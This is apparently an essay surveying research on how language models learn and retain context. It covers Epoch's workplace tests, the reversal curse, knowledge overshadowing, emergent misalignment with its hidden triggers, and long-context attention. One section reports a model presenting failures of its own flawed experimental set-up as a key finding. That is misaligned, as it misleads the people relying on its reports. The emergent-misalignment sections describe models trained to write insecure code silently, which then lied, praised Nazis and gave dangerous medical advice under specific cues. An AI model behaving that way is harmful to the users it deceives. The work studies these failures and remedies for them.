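The boundary Collins draws is also close to one that developers face. When experts agree on what counts as success, a program can often grade a model's attempts, and training by reward can then take the model beyond what it learned from text. No such program exists for questions that experts still dispute, so to that extent Collins has described a limit of present training.

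However, an agreed measure of success is not always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a recent human paper. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper. The goal was a measurable gain in performance, so the task was about as closed as research gets. Yet after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent. Two newer models that already knew of the technique did better but did not fully solve the task either.

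This supports the modest claim, since models did better once the idea was in their training text. It also shows that being closed is not the only thing that makes a domain easy for machines. A program can check a step in a proof almost instantly, but checking an idea about training takes an expensive experiment, so a model can try far fewer ideas.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's everyday work, where much of the standard is unwritten. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results as they would a colleague's work, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We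 tried to automate Epoch*). Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Collins's account fits a failure in graphic design well. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer, who had presumably learned from colleagues what to leave out, produced a simple one. The account fits another failure less well. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful experimenter in any field, inside Epoch or not, would have checked the set-up first.

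In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This kind of judgement evidently varies between models in a way that standard tests do not detect.

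These are serious weaknesses, and Collins would expect them, but they do not look permanent. If the scores from the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 65 to 82 per cent from one version to the next, and the written record of how Epoch works is unlikely to have improved nearly as much. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

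### What expert tutors do but do not mention

Even a complete record of what experts say about their work would leave out what they cannot put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked whether a model could find some of this in records of experts at work. They used written mathematics tutoring conversations in which a primary-school child makes a mistake. For each mistake, the data included a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

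Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It produced an eight-step guide. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and divided them into five groups, four of which received a guide. After removing those who had not followed instructions or paid attention, they kept 456 people. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the expert's score minus the novice's, averaged over these two measures.

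| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Guide from the interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices who used the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and clearly better than novices who had the experts' own account of what they do. The experts' replies therefore contained useful information that had not come out in the interviews, and a language model found it and put it into words.

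It may have found something fairly simple. Most of the advantage over the interview guide was in how caring the replies were, and usefulness did not differ reliably. The model's second step was for tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies in that group opened with a phrase such as "Good try". When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tutoring tips from a college website helped it about as much overall as the guide from the conversations, although the replies were less useful. GPT-4o also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample and ranked them in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation for usefulness alone was only 0.54. Nobody measured whether children would learn more.

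In one check that bears directly on Collins and Thorne, Cho and colleagues used other models to repeat the part in which models write the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave broadly the same results as GPT-4o, but the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku wrote guides that did not improve its replies. All of them had the same kind of record to learn from, so the difference lay in the models. The newer models could do more with a text, which the bold claim rules out.

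### Letting a model listen

The tutors and children communicated in writing, so GPT-4o could read everything they said to each other. Physicists mostly talk, but their talk can be recorded. Collins and Thorne concede that language models can now handle speech, or very nearly, and that access to it could give them more of the tacit knowledge on which science depends. They imagine a model that joins a community of gravitational-wave physicists and learns by listening, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack something, as Collins did. He came to understand the field well, but he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole and could not make every judgement that the physicists made. A model would need to learn general physics first and then the speciality, as physicists do. That would be a demanding task for engineers and physicists, but Collins and Thorne do not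 argue that it must fail.

Collins and Thorne think it would be dangerous to let speech flow into models without limit. Scientists keep their talk reliable by controlling who takes part. Members of an expert group have been through the same training, know whom to trust and drop most bad ideas before anyone outside the group hears them. A model has no such group around it. Developers instead restrict what it learns or correct it afterwards, and Collins and Thorne believe neither would be possible with a continual stream of conversation from everywhere. Cranks and propagandists would then have the same access as physicists, much as they do on social media.

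This is a good reason not to train models on whatever anyone says, but it does not apply to a laboratory that records its own meetings and trains a model for its own use. The group still decides who belongs, and the model stays within the group. The laboratory's problem would be that its experts might speak less freely. Experts discuss half-formed ideas and other people's mistakes openly because they know who is in the room. The laser builders of the 1970s were careful about what they told visitors from rival universities, and they would have been more careful around a model that retained everything they said and might later be used by anyone.

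## Facts and habits that lose the circumstances in which they were learned

If a laboratory trained a model on recordings of its meetings, each remark would slightly change the model's weights, but the model would not contain the recordings themselves. The circumstances of a remark, such as who made it and about which experiment, might leave no usable trace. Critics have this sort of loss in mind when they object that language models lose context as they generalise. Experiments confirm that it happens, but they also show that models can generalise too little as well as too much. Some facts stay so close to the wording of the training text that a model cannot use them to answer a question that approaches them from another direction, while some habits spread far beyond the cases in which the model learned them.

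### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts about people who do not exist, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small new set of texts. For some of the people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each of these facts appeared in 30 phrasings. Another set of facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements work both ways.

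When the description came first in both training and the question, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the question reversed the training order, it scored 0.1 per cent. For facts learned with the name first, it scored 50 per cent in the same order and zero in reverse. The model showed no partial learning of the reversed facts, since it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and a question-and-answer format did not help.

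The same asymmetry appeared in questions about real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This second result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals.

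Reversing a fact takes more than swapping two names because each relation has its own inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle's teacher was Plato, not that Aristotle taught Plato, so a model that swapped the names in every sentence would make new mistakes.

Training by prediction explains the failure fairly well. When a model learns from "A is B", training reduces −log p(B | A), the error in predicting B after A. In any consistent set of probabilities, this quantity is bound to the reverse one:

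p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B).

A learner that raised p(B | A) without changing p(A) or p(B) would therefore have to raise p(A | B) too. But a network computes each prediction separately from its weights instead of deriving both from one table, and training corrects only the prediction that the text requires. Berglund and colleagues describe the adjustment as myopic because it does not account for having to predict A from B later.

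A database that stores "A is B" can look the fact up from either end, so the reversal curse is not a limit of all computers. It is not a limit of text either, because the training text contained the fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that it is not inherent in the architecture, although several researchers have called it a fundamental failure of models that predict one token after another. They prove that a simplified transformer with a single layer, trained only on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. They also prove that the same network gets the answer right if the training data include statements that link each person to themselves.

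In a real model with a billion weights, these extra statements had to take a particular form, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This statement does not mention Bob, but the model also learns that Alice's husband is Bob, and can then apply to Bob what it has learned about Alice's husband. On 100 invented couples, accuracy on the reversed question rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. It came close to 100 per cent when the "names" were numbers of one token each and fell to 10 per cent for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn a shortcut and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. The method is far from a complete fix, but one working case shows that the architecture does not rule out reversal.

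### Two entries for one fact

Other repairs change what the model has to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

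*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested LLaDA, which learns to fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one, on pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA supplied the following line 48.8 per cent of the time and the preceding line 42.4 per cent. Qwen2.5, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 75.9 and 38.0 per cent. LLaDA's gap between the two directions was much smaller, mostly because it was much worse than Qwen2.5 at supplying the following line.

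In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that such methods had repaired. They trained models to restore hidden words in sentences. On Berglund's invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost nothing to 86 per cent for one kind of model and 45 per cent for another. But when they never hid the name at the start of the sentence, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell back to zero.

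Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the repaired models' internal activity for "A is B" was far from their activity for its reverse. The two should be close if the models held one fact that they could read in both directions. The researchers also looked for a standard step leading from a fact to its reverse, but a simple classifier could not tell that step from a step to some other fact. The models seem to have stored each direction separately. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link. If the finding holds, these methods repair the directions that developers train but leave the cause in place.

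Developers have nonetheless greatly reduced the symptom. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. On facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the original direction and 74 per cent of reversed ones. When it could reason in writing first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from a larger body of training text, which is more likely to state a fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues had warned that this could hide the problem without removing it.

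Calderon and colleagues also gave the models the reversed questions in multiple-choice form, and these were no harder than the direct ones. They conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but fail to recall it. But the choices include the missing name, so a model can go from each name to the description, which is the direction it learned. Written reasoning could work similarly, by producing candidates to test. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash remember simple facts partly by bringing up related facts first. These results show that models can work around the missing direction, but not that they had learned the link in both directions.

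Reversal is only one example of how closely recall depends on the setting in which a fact was learned. When Calderon and colleagues gave the strongest models the Wikipedia passage leading up to each fact, the models supplied 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without the passage or written reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

### The same facts, trained and read

A model that cannot reverse a fact from its training can reverse the same fact when that fact is in its context window. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference using several sets of invented facts. For each set, the study either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or put them all in its context window, then asked the same questions. On Berglund's celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored close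 to zero on reversed questions because it always chose names it had been trained to predict. The model with the facts in its context window scored close to the maximum.

The pattern was similar for simple logic. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. It reached this conclusion much more reliably when it read the premises than when it had trained on them. The researchers also built a larger world of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts in the set pointed to the same answer. Reading the facts barely helped in the hardest test, where the model had only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and had to infer everything that followed.

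Their fix uses the model's stronger reasoning in context to make up for its weaker generalization from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model reads the training texts in its context window and writes out what follows from them. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it derives that zax are shorter than trillips. The researchers add these sentences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked as well as giving the model the facts in context, and often better. The added sentences contain no new information, but they make the model predict what the original text only implied. The experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, so the size of the benefit in ordinary use is uncertain.

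Writing out inferences in advance cannot be a complete answer, because whoever does it has to guess what people will later want to ask. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explains the problem by comparing language models with rats in a maze. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty pass food and water without stopping, but if they return hungry, they run straight to the food, because they learned where it was before they needed it. The paper argues that training by prediction seldom produces this kind of learning, since the model stores information in the form that the current task requires.

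They propose keeping the original texts and retrieving the relevant one into the context window when a question comes up. Models with such a memory did better on reversals and on finding new goals in a maze. But the experimenters used a perfect search that always returned the right text, which a real search may fail to do. Finding the right text may be hardest for questions that nobody foresaw, because they may share few words with the text that answers them. Still, the proposal shows that the weakness lies in systems whose only lasting memory is their weights, and engineers can build systems that have another.

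### When a common pattern drowns out a condition

A model can fail to use facts that are in its context window. ChatGPT answered the Monty Hall puzzle with glass doors as though the question had not mentioned the glass. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study such failures systematically in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When they asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" outweighed "African". GPT-4o was asked the chance that a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box would be found alive. It correctly answered zero when the question was short, but when a longer version also described the radioactive source and the rest of the apparatus, it answered 50 per cent, which is the answer to the usual puzzle, where the cat starts out alive.

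Zhang and colleagues define overshadowing with two groups of statements that share most of their words. One group is common in the training data and leads to answer Y, and the other is rare and leads to a different answer. The relative hallucination rate is

R = p(Y | rare question) / p(Y | common question).

If R is 0, the model never gives the common answer to the rare question. If R is 1, the words that distinguish the two questions have no effect. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, so that they could control how often each statement occurred. They found that R grew with the logarithm of three quantities. For P, the number of common statements for each rare one, the law is

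R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to the results. Going from 2 common statements per rare one to 10 thus adds as much to R as going from 10 to 50. The law has the same form for the length of the question relative to the distinguishing words, and for the size of the model. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one of seven, so the relative length is 7, and a model answered with the name of the country's leader.

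All the training statements counted as true, so false data cannot be the cause. Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted law to predict how often other models would make such errors after fine-tuning on ordinary language. On average the predictions were off by 8 per cent of the actual rate, which is good for a law fitted to meaningless tokens. But the law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 100 per cent. Larger models overshadowed more, but the researchers enlarged the models, up to 13 billion weights, while keeping the data the same. Developers usually enlarge both, so the law does not predict that each new generation will be worse.

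Their repair works while the model is answering and requires no retraining. A program removes words from the question one at a time to find the one that the model is neglecting. If X is the full question and X′ the question without that word, the program scores each possible next token y by

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′).

Bengio is a likely answer with or without "African", so the method lowers his score and raises the scores of names that the word makes more likely. On a test that asks for familiar proverbs with an unfamiliar last word, it raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 28.8 to 41.9 per cent. The model's weights did not change, so it must already have contained some of the right answers. But it still got most of the proverbs wrong, and the method corrects each answer without undoing the effects of training.

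Zhang and colleagues suspect that overshadowing is a by-product of generalisation, because a learner that extends common patterns to new cases will sometimes extend them too far. If that is right, any system that learns from uneven data will make some such errors, and better training can reduce them but not eliminate them. The experiments cover only language models trained to predict tokens, so they cannot establish that this holds for all learners. They do show that present training produces overshadowing, and that the amount depends on the mix of data, which developers can change.

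### Insecure code and the habits that came with it

In overshadowing, a model follows a pattern despite a condition that should have stopped it. Fine-tuning can have the same effect on a model's behaviour as a whole. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, without warning the user, whenever it was asked for help with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

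Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and even a very small addition to the weights can cause it. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's refusals, because an affected model may still refuse a directly harmful request.

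In a comparison set, the users explained that they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. The original study found no emergent misalignment after training on this set, even though the model again learned to write insecure code. The wider change therefore depended on the context in which the model wrote the code as well as on the code itself. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that training discards context, because a sentence of explanation in the training data greatly changed what the model learned.

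### Stating the circumstances during training

Inoculation prompting makes use of this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to learn only one of the two habits shown in its training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. But when they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

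The likely explanation is that the instruction reduces the error that training has to correct. Without it, the model gives Spanish words a low probability, so the error is large and training has to change the weights a good deal. With the instruction, Spanish words are more probable from the start, so the error is smaller and training pushes the model less toward producing Spanish everywhere.

Tan and colleagues tested this by comparing different instructions. For the insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed almost all of the emergent misalignment, as did a more specific sentence saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error. A nearly identical sentence that didn't mention the error had no effect. In another experiment, they first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied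 on these names worked as inoculations only after this training. An instruction therefore works if it leads the model to expect the habit.

The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, which was the task, and did about as well as before on general tests. Training models to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused emergent misalignment, and the "evil" instruction worked there too. Tan and colleagues suggest that models treat such data as a sign of bad intent, and that the instruction accounts for that intent. This explanation is strained for recorder solos, and they say that parts of their results remain mysterious.

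### What brings the habit back

Dubiński and colleagues then checked whether the misalignment was gone or still appeared in some conversations. They returned to the models trained on insecure code for educational purposes, which had looked harmless in 2025. GPT-4.1 trained on those data gave misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The habit had still spread, but the explanation in the training data had confined it to conversations that resembled those data.

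The same thing happened with two more obvious remedies. One is to dilute bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes of which 20 per cent, all for fish, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a message about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation looked well behaved even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. Yet even when only 20 per cent was insecure code, 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned if it was asked to format them as Python code. The other remedy is to train on good data afterwards, but 10,000 good examples did not remove the effect.

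Inoculation leaves its own trigger, the instruction. Restoring it brings the behaviour back, which is perhaps to be expected, since the model trained on bad answers whenever the instruction was present. More worryingly, instructions with the opposite meaning can do the same. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the unwanted trait appeared under the prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", and also under one that merely described good and evil as hard to define. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the special circumstances, so that ordinary prompts would not contain it by accident. Every tested prompt that contained the word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it or replaced it with an English synonym often did too.

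So the model keeps some of the circumstances of its training, but as cues of wording and format. A person who had agreed to write insecure code for a class would know that the agreement ends with the class, and that "you are not evil" does not renew it. The model has learned something closer to a link between those cues and a way of behaving.

Newer variants weaken the link but do not eliminate it. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights, which reduces leakage substantially, although a version that better preserves the wanted habits loses part of that advantage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies the instruction selectively and reports less leakage in all 36 comparisons, though some remained. Dubiński and colleagues found less leakage when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, which is closer to how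 Anthropic has used inoculation in training its own models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests additional training that teaches the model to give the same answers when the instruction is restored as it gives without it. This training targets a trigger the developer already knows about, so a developer who does not know that the bad examples were all about fish could not use it against that trigger.

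These differences between methods indicate that emergent misalignment comes from current training. The same architecture shows more or less of it depending on what surrounds the bad examples, and nothing in the experiments points to a limit of text or of computers. The experiments are small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remedies reduce bad behaviour even when the triggers are present. But none of the remedies they tested removed the cause, and the standard evaluations could not reveal this because their questions used ordinary wording.

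## Long documents and long tasks: what a model retains

Language models reason better about facts in their context window than about the same facts learned in training, so an obvious way to preserve context is to put more of it in the window. *RealCLI* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists several 2026 models with windows of a million tokens, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, more than *War and Peace*. A model that accepts this much text may still fail to use a particular sentence in it.

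Researchers test this by hiding a sentence, called the needle, in a long text and asking about it. Early versions were too easy because the question repeated words from the needle, so a model only had to match them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the shared words. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The researchers hid the needles in passages from books and varied the length of the text and the position of the needle.

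GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, scored 99.3 per cent on short texts but 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens. Most of the others fell below half their short-text scores. GPT-4.1 scored 64.7 per cent at 128,000 tokens. When the question did share words with the needle (the hidden information the model had to find), models had much less trouble at the same lengths, so length mainly hurts their ability to notice connections that don't rely on shared wording. Position can matter too. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models used information best near the start or end of a text.

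Some newer models have nearly overcome this problem. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of a million characters, or about 200,000 tokens, and required models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one example, a sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish of salt cod. In one version of the test, a second hidden sentence supplied the missing fact, in this case what brandade is. Gemini 3 Flash cited each of the two sentences more than 99 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 cited each at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 65 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. A model that already knows what brandade is needs only the sentence about Stuart.

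Asking for citations also raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. The same models could find more when prompted differently, so some of their errors came from how they approached the task.

Broader tests still find a decline. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight kinds of task, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Its scores average performance over a range of lengths. Raising the upper limit of that range from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3 per cent on average, but by only 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The loss also depended on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving planted passages fell from 85 to 50, but it still scored 98 at learning to classify items from examples in the context window.

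The average overstates how much models forget, because some models never received the whole text. When a text was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle. These cuts cannot explain the fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose window holds a million tokens.

The decline is shrinking as models improve. In the GraphWalks test, a model reads a long list of links between points and must name the points a given number of steps away. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at a million. The later Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4.

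Longer inputs can also make models invent answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most also made up more answers about things the documents did not mention. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of such answers rose from 3 to 12 per cent.

### Why attention thins out

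Part of the explanation is arithmetic. To process a token, attention gives every token it can look back at a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its share is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose that one of n tokens is relevant, that its score is higher than the others' by Δ, and that the others all have the same score. The relevant token's share is then

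a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−Δ)).

A lead of 10 gives the relevant token about 22,000 times the weight of any other. Among 1,000 tokens, it receives 96 per cent of the attention. Among a million tokens, the others are so numerous that it receives only about 2 per cent. Solving for the lead gives

Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(a / (1 − a)).

The first term grows with the logarithm of the text's length, while the second depends only on the share of attention the relevant token should receive. For that token to keep 96 per cent of the attention as the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, its lead must rise from 10 to 16.9. Networks keep the activations used to compute scores within bounds, which limits the lead, so the token's share of attention will fall once the text is long enough. *AdaRoPE* (2026) calls this attention dilution.

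Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the effect inside a small model they had trained to find the document that answers a question, with the whole collection in its context window. The model chose correctly 95.8 per cent of the time with 500 documents, but only 0.2 per cent of the time with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of what attention passed on fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal that was still strong but consisted almost entirely of irrelevant text.

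Dilution was only part of the difficulty. The researchers had filled the collection with documents that nearly answered the questions, and an ordinary search system built from the same model also fell, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent. The small model had also trained on collections of only 256 documents, but Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model made for long texts, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent on the same task.

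Since the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length, one repair is to multiply every score by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed this, with a factor s that the model learns. The lead becomes sΔ ln n, and the relevant token's share is about

1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ)),

which no longer shrinks with length if sΔ is greater than 1. Gollapudi and colleagues combined this with a step that kept only the 256 most promising documents. Their model then chose correctly about 20 per cent of the time among 10,000 documents, level with the search system.

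The repair can work completely on simpler tests. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), it raised a model's success at finding a single needle in 64,000 tokens from 1 to 100 per cent. Success at tracing a value through a chain of variables rose only from 0 to 21 per cent. Even at 16,000 tokens, the model scored only 17 per cent on the tracing task without the repair and 19 per cent with it, so most of the difficulty had another cause.

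The logarithm is also not always the right factor, because the calculation above assumes that all the irrelevant tokens score equally. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the highest, and that it can range from the square root of the logarithm to its square. *AdaRoPE* argues that each of a model's parallel attention units, called heads, needs its own adjustment.

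Other repairs change how a model represents the positions of words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the NoLiMa benchmark from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent at 32,000 tokens. But the modified model scored 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens, so it still lost about half its accuracy at 32,000 tokens.

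Dilution is therefore a limit of the formula that one architecture uses to turn scores into shares. Nakanishi found that developers can replace the formula even after a model's initial training and still gain some of the benefit.

### The cost of keeping every token

Attention can look back at a token only if the system has stored two lists of numbers for it in each layer. One list, the key, determines the token's score, and the other, the value, is what the token contributes to the result. The memory this takes is

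2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token, usually at two bytes per number. That comes to 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the same million tokens stored as plain text take up about 4 megabytes.

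Processing time also grows. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reduces it by letting each token attend to only a limited number k of earlier tokens. For a text of L tokens, the computation needed for attention then grows with kL instead of L². *CypherTurn* (2026) notes that output quality remained comparable to that of the company's earlier model with full attention. However, the step that selects the k tokens may leave out one that matters. The method also still stores every token, so other developers concentrate on storage. *RealCLI* describes one 2026 model whose design centres on compressing the stored keys and values.

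These resource demands don't make it impossible for a model to keep a whole text, but compression has a mathematically provable limit.

### What a fixed memory and a single vector cannot do

Some architectures have a memory of fixed size that they update with each new token, so a long text takes no more space than a short one. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, show that models of this kind cannot copy arbitrarily long texts. The underlying reason is a matter of counting. A memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ different texts of n tokens. Whenever

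n > b / log₂ V,

there are more texts than states, so at least two texts leave the memory in the same state, and the model cannot repeat both correctly.

This holds for any computer, and for people too if their memories are finite. But it assumes that the text can be anything and that the model cannot reread it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a memory of a billion bits (125 megabytes) could in principle hold up to 60 million random tokens, and more of ordinary prose, which is partly predictable. The proof therefore does not rule out remembering a book. In practice, models with fixed memories remember far less than this limit allows. Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers were much better than such models at copying and retrieving information from the context window. A transformer avoids the limit because its memory grows with the text, which is also why it needs so much memory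 and computation.

The other proof concerns search. Many retrieval systems represent each document and the question as vectors, each a list of d numbers, and return the k documents whose vectors best match the question's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that d limits which sets of documents any question can retrieve.

When d = 1, each document is a single number, which the system multiplies by the question's number to score the match. The documents with the largest numbers rank highest if the question's number is positive, and those with the smallest rank highest if it is negative. Four documents form six pairs, but only two of those pairs can rank as the top two. In general, n documents form 2ⁿ combinations, while the number that a question can separate from the rest grows only about as fast as nᵈ. In a large enough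 collection, some combinations are therefore impossible to retrieve, however well developers train the system.

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test with very simple questions about short biographies, and leading systems failed it. Gollapudi and colleagues used it to compare a single-vector search system with their repaired model, which read all the biographies in its context window. With 46 biographies, the search system ranked a correct one first 17.6 per cent of the time, and the repaired model did so 50.1 per cent of the time. With 10,000, the scores were 2.9 and 13.5 per cent.

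The theorem cannot explain the failure with 46 biographies, because each vector contained far more numbers than there were documents, enough to represent every combination. That failure comes from what the system had learned. The theorem applies only to single vectors of fixed length, and engineers can avoid its limit by searching for words or by giving each document several vectors.

### Searching and taking notes

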